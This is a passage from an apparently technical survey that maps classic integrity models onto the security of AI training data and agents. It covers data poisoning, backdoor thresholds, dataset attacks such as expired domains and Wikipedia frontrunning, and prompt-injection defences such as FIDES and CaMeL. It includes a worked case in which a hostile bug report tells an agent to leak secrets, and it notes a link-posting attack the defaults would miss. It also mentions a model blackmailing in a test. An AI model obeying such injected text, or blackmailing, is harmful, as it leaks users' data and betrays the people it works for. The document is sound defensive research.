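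Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list. Training has no reason to connect the German trait to the name, and attributes it to the task instead. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the student shows a fraction L of the trait:

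L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The value q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. For 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. If the added data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

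Adding clean data does not usually have this effect. In other studies that Clarke and colleagues cite, it weakened the poison or made no difference, as Souly and colleagues also found. Clarke and colleagues ran their own experiments on two small language models and an image classifier, using data they had constructed, and did not test pretraining. Nearly all the language experiments used LoRA. Full fine-tuning also taught one model to answer in German, but in most of those runs the behavior disappeared later in training. The German answers also disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

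Even so, the result undermines any scheme that endorses data item by item. A supplier's lists may pass every test on their own and still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data, so the developer has to test a model trained on the full mixture. Participants at the 1987 workshop had a similar doubt about Clark and Wilson's model, whose certifiers approve procedures one at a time.

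The finding also implies that a developer should store integrity labels in a separate record that the training program can use but the model never reads. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags naming the model that wrote the text, because such a feature can become the trigger.

### A separate module for each source

In an ordinary model, any document can affect any weight. If each source could affect only its own part of the model, a developer could leave out the parts that came from untrusted sources. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, defined this property precisely. Let A be the set of permitted sources, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical for every source in A. The model has the property if, for every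 input x,

M_D(A, x) = M_D′(A, x),

where M gives the probabilities of all possible outputs. Tiwari and colleagues intended A to be the sources that a user may see, but it could equally be the sources that a payment may depend on.

Their design trains one module, called an expert, for each source. The part that chooses experts for an input must also learn nothing from the excluded sources. In tests on two older language models, GPT-2 and OPT, the design slowed answers by at most 1.9% when the experts ran in parallel.

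In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a larger version. They trained a shared 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens of web text and froze it. They then trained seven more modules on 50 billion tokens each, from sources such as news, code and academic papers. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but changed its performance little on unrelated tasks.

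In a smaller test with four sources, FlexOlmo had an average score of 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice as much computation and 46.3 with an equal amount. Isolating the sources therefore reduced performance only slightly at this size, but running several modules at once takes more computation per answer than running a single 7-billion-weight model.

The shared part of FlexOlmo was trained on web data. Every combination of modules includes it, so every combination stays at level 1, and the design isolates only the better sources. The design's practical benefit is easier recovery, because a developer who learns that a supplier's data was poisoned can remove one module instead of retraining the whole model.

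Later designs isolate sources less strictly. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the later stages of training, with modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Keeping the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does, made the results much worse, so they unfroze those layers in stages and averaged the resulting versions. The combined model scored 49.1, against 50.5 for full retraining, but each source affects layers that every task uses. To remove one source, a developer would have to average the remaining versions again and retrain the part that chooses between modules.

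*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trains all the modules in a single run, so that dangerous knowledge, such as virology, can be switched off for users who don't need it. Serving five combinations of knowledge this way takes a fifth as much compute as training five separate models on filtered data, and the method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But in the main experiment, each batch of virology text also had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights. That is acceptable for removing knowledge that takes many documents to learn, but it makes the method a poor guarantee against a backdoor, which may need only 250 documents.

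All these methods require someone to sort the training data first. *EMO* (2026) notes that labels by subject can be ambiguous and difficult to obtain for a whole pretraining collection. Labeling data by source is easier when a developer buys it from known suppliers, and hardest when it comes from the web.

### Votes among separately trained models

A different approach keeps every source but limits how much each poisoned document can affect the model's answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's contents. The models then vote on each answer. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

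Suppose 500 models vote, 400 for answer A and 100 for answer B. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After 149 such changes A still wins by 251 to 249, and after 150 the vote is tied. In general, an answer with V₁ votes is safe from k changes if the runner-up has V₂ votes and

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

A limit like this could justify an endorsement. It holds for any poison, even if nobody can detect it, and a developer can calculate it separately for each answer. Its strength depends on how well each model learns from its small part of the data. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but only nine on small colour photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture holds and the models use the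 most data-efficient learning method, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to an agent's choice of tools. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel restores the speed but needs far more hardware.

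Guarantees for free text are much weaker, because the models may disagree on wording even when they agree on substance. In a test with 20 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, plain voting guaranteed the first token against nine changes in fewer than 10% of answers. Actual attacks succeeded much less often than the guarantees allow. Across three models, voting cut the highest success rate of a known poisoning attack from 48.9% to 5.7%.

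Ghitu and Wicker protect only the fine-tuning. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could appear in every copy and make them all vote for the attacker's answer. Protecting pretraining the same way would mean splitting the web text too. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by at least 501 votes, which takes at least 501 models. If 501 models shared the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, each would get about 519 million. By the same rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model of 26 million weights instead of 13 billion.

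Splitting the data at random before voting also gives little protection against a supplier who poisons everything it delivers, because the poisoned examples end up in most of the parts. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) instead train one model per supplier. The models then generate new training answers together, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible token is scored by the lowest probability any model gives it. If one model has learned to begin its answers with "Eagle" and gives that word a probability of 95%, but another gives it 0.1%, its score is 0.1%. The developer then trains a fresh model on the new answers. Users run only this final model, so the extra computation happens during training.

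The fresh model kept the traits the suppliers shared and lost most of the others. In one test, two suppliers taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each secretly passed on a preference for a different animal through lists of numbers. The final model kept the joke in 86% of its answers, while its combined preference for the two animals rose by only about half a percentage point. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* notes that the method needs several datasets for the same task and doesn't stop a model from learning a hidden trait from any one of them.

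This is close to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty, with suppliers in place of employees, and it likewise fails if the parties collude. In a test with four models, where any three could approve a token, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 to 36 in 80 as the number of models trained on bad advice rose from one to three. Narang and colleagues also warn that one actor posing as several suppliers could fake the agreement. The developer therefore has to know who is behind each dataset, which is possible for contracted suppliers but rarely for web pages.

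## Certifying the steps that turn raw data into a model

Training data from a carefully chosen supplier can still be corrupted after it arrives. A developer's staff collect, deduplicate, filter and label the text, and anyone who controls one of those steps can slip in their own examples. Clark and Wilson's rules suit this threat better than Biba's levels, because the staff and their programs all have the highest integrity level.

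### The pipeline in Clark and Wilson's terms

Web crawls and vendor files are unconstrained data items. So are the judgements that staff type in when they label examples. The released dataset, the filter code, the training configuration and the weights are constrained data items. Each step between them is a transformation procedure and needs a matching check:

| Step | Input | Output | Verification |
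|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages and vendor files | Stored snapshot | Compare hashes with the supplier's list |
| Deduplication | Snapshot | Snapshot without repeats | Rerun the step and compare hashes |
| Filtering | Deduplicated snapshot | Clean set | Rerun the step and audit a sample by hand |
| Labelling | Clean set and staff judgements | Training set | Have a second person label a sample |
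| Training run | Training set and configuration | Weights | Hash the final weights and test the model |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Hashes work well for stored data, but the training run is harder to check. Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights change constantly during training, so an auditor has no fixed hash to compare them with. Two runs with the same data and code can also produce different weights, so a mismatch after a rerun does not prove tampering. A developer could record the weights, random seeds and data batches at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this would take far too much storage.

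Filter code is a data item while an engineer edits it and a transformation procedure once it runs. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could replace the filter with a less accurate one or sabotage it during development, for example by poisoning the examples used to train it to detect poisoned data. Those examples should therefore be constrained data items too.

Clark and Wilson left each firm to define "valid". A training dataset could be valid if every document in it came from a recorded source through approved code, or if a model trained on it will behave safely. A computer can check the first definition, much as it can check that a firm's books balance. The second is more like requiring the books to be accurate, which a balance check can't establish.

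### Three people and five triples

Suppose the firm that pays invoices wants to fine-tune a downloaded model to copy suppliers' letters into its invoice form. Farah handles the data, Gil trains the model, and Hugo certifies the software. The access triples are:

- (Farah, collect, {snapshot, downloaded model})
- (Farah, filter, {snapshot, clean set})
- (Gil, label, {clean set, training set})
- (Gil, train, {downloaded model, training set, configuration, weights})
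- (Farah, release, {weights, released model})

Each triple also includes the log. Hugo has no triple because rule E4 forbids him from running what he certifies. In the NIST-published summary of the 1987 workshop, separation of duty also bars programmers from using their own programs in production. Gil therefore writes the filter that Farah runs, and Farah writes the training code and configuration that Gil runs. A new version counts as unconstrained until Hugo adds its hash to the approved list.

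The table shows what each rule does when an attacker controls one account.

| Rule | Account | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Gil | Add examples to the training set in a text editor | The computer refuses, because only "label" may change that set |
| E2 | Farah | Start a training run | The computer refuses, because Farah has no triple for "train" |
| E3 | None yet | Log in as Gil with a guessed password | The login fails, but E3 gives no help once the attacker is in |
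| E4 | Gil | Install a weaker version of the filter | The computer refuses, because only Hugo can approve a version |
| C1 | A storage administrator | Replace the clean set on disk | The hash check fails before training |
| C2 | Farah | Hide extra examples in the training code | Hugo should find them before certifying the code |
| C3 | Farah | Collect data, train on it and release the model alone | This fails if Hugo certified a list that divides the work |
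| C4 | Any | Do damage within the account's permissions | The log shows which account did it and what to undo |
| C5 | Farah | Collect letters that contain poison | The filter should reject them, but nobody can certify that it will |

Two other attacks succeed. An attacker using Gil's account can enter false labels through the approved "label" procedure, so a second person should label a sample. An attacker using Hugo's account can approve a malicious filter, which Farah will then run, believing it is safe. None of the nine rules prevents this, because E4 lets a single certifier change the list. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each change to a dataset or filter. If every version needed both Gil's signature as author and Hugo's as reviewer, the attacker would have to take over both accounts. In a team of three, however, nobody could change the filter while either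 of them was on holiday. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures carry "significant productivity taxes".

### When the data changes after the check

Many public datasets had a weakness at the collection step. Large image datasets often contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each, because distributing the images would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, sometimes years after the list was made. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could change the images in the meantime, an attack they called split-view poisoning.

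An attacker can replace images in a dataset without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that expired when their owners stopped paying and serving different pictures at the old addresses. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced those for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. Attacks in earlier experiments had succeeded with that share, though in those the attacker could also change the captions.

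A second attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a site at predictable times. Wikipedia copies its articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when each article would be copied to within about half an hour. An attacker who vandalises an article just before then gets the bad text into the permanent copy, even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and up to 25.3% of Wikipedia in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below these figures.

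The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash with each address. If x is the image when the maintainer lists it and x′ is the image that arrives later, the downloader keeps x′ only if

H(x′) = H(x),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Only two of the ten datasets originally included hashes, and most download scripts ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets adopted hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program.

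Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing a picture changes its hash, just as tampering does. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

A site can counter frontrunning by copying its articles in random order or by delaying the copy's release while editors review it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither these measures nor hashing helps with a general web crawl, which has no trusted earlier version to hash and no editors to review it. A hash check also accepts a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

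### Signatures, build records and parts lists

Since 2023 the software industry has extended the same idea from datasets to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop the format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program lists every file in the model with its hash. The publisher signs that list. A user can then check the files and the signer's claimed identity with one command, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for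 sharing models and datasets, also supports the format.

Model signing meets part of Clark and Wilson's rule C1, because it reveals changes to the file, and part of their rule E3, because it identifies the signer. It does not show how the signer made the model, so Farah's firm could confirm that its downloaded model came from the named publisher and still receive a backdoor that the publisher had missed.

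Build records document how a model was made. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes two tools first developed for ordinary software. SLSA defines a record of the process that produced a file, which meets much of C4. However, the TanStack attack showed that a malicious package can carry a valid SLSA record. With in-toto, a project owner specifies who should perform each step and in what order, and a user can check signed records against that plan. Of these tools, in-toto comes closest to the access triples of E2. But it detects violations after they happen, whereas Clark and Wilson wanted the computer to prevent them. Someone must also judge whether the plan separates duties properly, as C3 requires.

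A bill of materials for a model is a machine-readable list of the datasets, software and earlier models used to build it. In a draft for the IETF, Sharif objects that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it. A bill of materials therefore meets none of the nine rules on its own, but it helps whoever carries out the C1 check identify which items to inspect. It also helps developers identify which models to withdraw when a dataset is found to be poisoned.

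Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel combine several of these tools in Atlas. It runs each step inside trusted hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement of what ran. A verifier can then detect a missing step, a step out of order or an unauthorised operator. This meets C4 and comes close to E1, because other programs on the machine cannot easily interfere with the data during a step. They tried Atlas on fine-tuning two models that are small by current standards. They cite separate work in which similar hardware slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 2 by less than 10%. Atlas does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

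Cryptographers have proposed replacing trust in the hardware with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation followed the stated steps without revealing its private inputs. Such a proof could establish that a set of weights came from a particular dataset and training program. However, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls such verification "hollow without credible claims about the data". *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) places the first gap in verification between the raw data and what the training program reads. Staff select and convert documents before training, and a proof that starts with the training run doesn't cover those steps. The proof could in principle be extended to cover them, but this is sometimes complicated. For instance, a photograph with a signed history may need decompressing before training, and the proof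 would have to include that step.

### Official guidance

In May 2025 American security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It mentions neither Clark nor Wilson, but several of its recommendations match their rules:

- Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version, which supports E3.
- A signed, append-only ledger should record every change, as C4 requires. Even a cropped image should go in as a new entry.
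- The training program should verify the database's certificate at the start of a run. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database. This is a C1 check with a clear consequence.
- Dataset and model providers should certify that their products contain no known compromised data.

The last recommendation resembles C5 but is much weaker, because "known" excludes any poison that nobody has found yet. NSA also advises organisations that cannot properly examine web-crawled data to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice.

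Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues count against the guidance's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples.

Banerjee and Aarne propose more safeguards against insiders than the agencies do. Besides shared authorisation, they recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, regular rehashing and a log of every transformation, which together cover much of C1 and C4. They also suggest splitting the filtering work among teams, so that no single insider knows the whole pipeline and can design poisoned data to get through it. This conflicts with certification, because a certifier has to see the whole pipeline to judge how the filters work together.

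### The filter nobody can certify

Training data can pass every check described so far and still be poisoned. Signatures and build records show that approved code processed the listed data without interference. Whether the result is safe to train on depends on the content filter, which takes in outside text and selects what to keep. C5 requires someone to certify that the filter handles any possible input correctly. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

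*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying the data, the training process and the finished model separately. Its test case was a malware detector. The data passed because a poison detector found no poisoned samples. The process failed because it lacked two hardening techniques, and the model missed every malicious sample that the testers had disguised. The separate results help explain the model's failure. But the data certificate shows only that one poison detector found nothing, and that detector could have missed poisoned samples.

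Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a detector would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training text, and take 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each as enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches a fraction r of poisoned text, the attacker must supply

287,500 / (1 − r) tokens.

For r = 99.9%, this is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training text. A filter that catches 99% lowers the requirement to 29 million. The calculation assumes that the filter removes no harmless text. If it removed 1% of that text, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens.

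The formula also treats the filter's misses as random, but an attacker who finds one kind of poison that always gets through needs only the original 250 documents. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing a filter regularly with known malicious samples. This would expose a filter that someone had swapped or damaged, but it wouldn't test whether the filter catches unfamiliar poison.

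Filtering can fail even without an attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Much of the cause was fine-tuning on answers written by a teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different teacher removed both behaviours, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. They do not yet know which features of the remaining data carry the behaviours. Their result supports Banerjee and Aarne's advice to record which model wrote each synthetic example.

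A developer can still certify a filter for a narrower task. Let S be the stored snapshot and D the filter's output. The certifier confirms that the surrounding code can only delete documents, so that

D ⊆ S,

and that every surviving document keeps the integrity level of its source. Ordinary code can guarantee both properties for any possible input, even if a language model decides what to delete. An attacker who fools that model can keep poison in the dataset or have useful text removed, but cannot insert new text or raise a label. Web pages that pass the filter therefore stay at level 1.

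## Deciding which inputs may trigger an agent's action

No filter raises a web-trained model above level 1, so Biba's rules, applied in full, would bar an agent from paying bills even if it had read no messages. Designers of agent defences avoid this by assuming that the model is trustworthy at the start of each run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explicitly treat the language model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request as trusted. This amounts to endorsing the weights without proof that they contain no backdoor. The rules then only have to control the text that the agent reads while it works.

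### Lowering the agent as it reads

An agent's context is everything the model receives at a given step: the user's request, earlier tool results and the model's own earlier output. Under the low-water mark, the context C is only as trustworthy as the worst message m in it:

il(C) = min { il(m) : m is in C }.

Calling a tool is an invocation in Biba's sense. If il(t) is the level that a tool t demands of its caller, the agent may call t only if

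il(t) ≤ il(C).

An agent that starts at level 3 and opens a web page at level 1 can still run a web search, but it can no longer make a payment. The payment restriction applies even if the page was harmless or the model would have ignored an attack.

### A hostile bug report, step by step

In May 2026 Microsoft added this rule to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, by releasing FIDES as an experimental feature. The name and the design come from Costa and colleagues. FIDES labels each piece of content for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, private or, for personal data and passwords, user identity). When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them.

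Microsoft illustrates the feature with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub and has four tools, which let it read an issue, read a file, post a public comment and write a file. An attacker opens a public issue describing a failed build on macOS. A footer in the issue, disguised as a system message, tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and paste its contents into a comment. Suppose the model follows these instructions and then also tries to overwrite a file.

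| Step | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the user's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| Read the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post the secret as a comment | None | Untrusted, private | Refused, because the context is private |
| Write a file | None | Untrusted, private | Refused, because the context is untrusted |

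The confidentiality check blocks the comment. The comment tool accepts only public contexts, so FIDES would refuse the call even if a trusted colleague had written the issue. The integrity check blocks the change to the file, and would do so even if the agent had never opened `.env`. In Microsoft's configuration, both refusals appear as approval requests that name the tool and the offending label. The user can override them unless the developer chooses a hard block instead.

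A cleverer attacker could leave the secret alone and write an issue that only asks the agent to reply that a fix is available at a link, which leads to malware. The context would then be untrusted but public. Microsoft states in its release post that FIDES refuses to post a comment while any untrusted content is in the context, but the code below that statement sets only the confidentiality limit. According to Microsoft's documentation, a developer makes a tool refuse untrusted contexts by setting `accepts_untrusted` to false, and in the example only the file-writing tool has this setting.

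Another setting complicates the answer because it lists the tools that may run in an untrusted context, and the example lists only the issue reader. If FIDES blocked every unlisted tool, it would block the comment, but also the reading of `.env`, which succeeds in Microsoft's walkthrough. In a later post, Microsoft says that agents working only on public repositories finish their tasks without approval. Based on this documentation, the agent would probably post the attacker's link under the project's name. The developer could block the comment tool in untrusted contexts too, but the agent would then need a person's approval to answer any public issue it had read, which is much of its job.

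Forgotten labels are a separate danger. Microsoft's two published defaults for unlabelled tools conflict on integrity, and even the stricter one treats an individual unlabelled item as trusted. Both treat unlabelled output as public, so neither would stop the agent from posting the password if the developer forgot to mark the contents of `.env` as private.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

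The triage example disables the part of FIDES that Costa and colleagues considered new. Their research version puts a program called a planner between the model and the tools. At each step, the planner sends the conversation to the model, receives a request for a tool, and passes the request to a policy engine. Everything the model writes inherits the label of the whole conversation, because the planner cannot reliably determine which passage influenced the model's output.

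The policy engine can apply two rules. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the choice of tool and all its arguments must be trusted. For a tool that sends information out, every recipient must already have the right to read it. Here the confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers, and combining two texts leaves only the readers they share. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads an email from Priya about unpublished sales figures and another from Marco. A reply based on both has the label

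{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco by itself. The recipient rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injected instruction can leak.

Under these rules, a simple agent soon gets stuck. Suppose a user says, "Read my latest three emails and send them to Dana on Slack." The agent reads the emails, becomes untrusted and can't send the message. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in memory and showing the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model then generates a call to send `#read_emails_0` to Dana, and the planner fills in the text just before the call runs. The emails never enter the model's context, so the context stays trusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

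FIDES hides a field only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the model can still see a trusted date or sender next to a hidden subject line. Hiding text does not raise its integrity. Dana's message still has the emails' low integrity, and an agent working for Dana should label it low-integrity.

If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to a quarantined model, a language model with no tools, and stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted. A hostile email can make the summary wrong or empty, but it can't add a recipient or start a payment.

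Other tasks require the planner's model to have information from the emails, such as whether any of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can query the quarantined model for a yes or no and reveal only that answer. Its labels therefore also record a value's type. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, and free text has no such limit. A policy may allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. The attacker can still choose the bit, and in the calendar example the date and the guests also come from the email, so the attacker can create a bogus meeting.

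### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the source of the banking example with the injected bill, has become the usual benchmark for these defences. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack chat, with 97 ordinary user tasks and about 35 attacker's goals, which vary slightly between versions. Testers pair each user task with each attacker's goal in the same environment and hide the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read during the task. They measure security by counting how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They also measure the share of user tasks it completes.

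Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the table, task completion is the percentage of tasks completed with no attack, and the last column omits cases they judged were not real successes.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
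| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks on both agents, and hiding text recovers some of the lost task completions. The checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%, while FIDES with checks reached 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the variables, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent under the same checks grew from 8 points to 16.

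The zeros depend on how the fields were labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. This was a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but someone deploying a real agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but on inspection none of them broke the policy.

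The policy is meant to block many of the lost tasks. The agent must choose its actions based on data it has read in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. If a customer asks the bank's agent to pay the bill in a file, reading the bill lowers the agent's integrity level, and the rule then blocks the payment just as it would block a transfer requested by an injected instruction.

In such cases an attacker may not need an instruction aimed at the agent. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. The agent finds a fake installation guide and runs the commands in it. A detector trained to spot injected instructions might miss the guide, because it looks like ordinary documentation and the user did ask the agent to follow it. The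 low-water mark blocks the commands because of where they came from.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates the user's request from untrusted text more strictly than FIDES, which lets the model choose each step after the previous one. In CaMeL, a model working only from the user's request and the tool descriptions first writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs the plan line by line and calls the tools. When the plan needs an address or a summary from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it.

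As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. The tags are necessary because a fixed plan does not guarantee sound values. In an email task from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the plan sets the subject and body of a message, and a quarantined model finds the recipient's address in an untrusted email. An injected instruction can't change the subject or body, but a false address in the email could misdirect the message unless the policy also checks the recipient. Some designs, including *Trident*, add checked steps for untrusted values like this address.

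*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. Suppose the triage agent's plan tags an issue as a bug if it reports a crash and as a question otherwise. A hostile issue can get the wrong tag, but it can't make the agent write a file, because no line of the plan writes one.

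According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, and an undefended agent completed 84%. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. These tests used OpenAI's o3, a later model than those in the FIDES tests, so the results do not show that CaMeL is the better design. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the runtime overhead to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Developers must also describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code for results it has never seen.

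CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from a program's behaviour without receiving the secret itself. One uses a step that depends indirectly on the secret. For example, if a plan fetches a public web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can learn the number of unpaid invoices by counting the visits. In the other, the attacker triggers an error, and the point where the program stops reveals something about the data. The developers also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces. FIDES has a similar gap, because it tracks the data passed to a tool but not what an observer can infer from the order of the calls. Costa and colleagues considered closing the gap too restrictive, because it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

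### Labels lost between agents

A system of several agents can lose the labels even if CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarises it and tells a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The instruction did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests from the coordinator as trusted. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

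The text gets a higher label as it passes from one agent to the next, so Biba's theorem no longer covers the transfer path. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each request into an instruction and a set of hidden variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they reach the other agent.

The test used a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and zero when labels carried over from one agent to the next. Every attack that succeeded when the agents were protected separately had passed from one agent to another as a trusted request.

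GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not mean it is immune, since attacks adapted to a particular model have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. Still, the benchmark's fixed attacks can no longer show whether a defence helps such a model.

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on the model. On another benchmark, in which several agents share professional tasks, it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Preserving the labels between agents lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

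### Meta's Rule of Two

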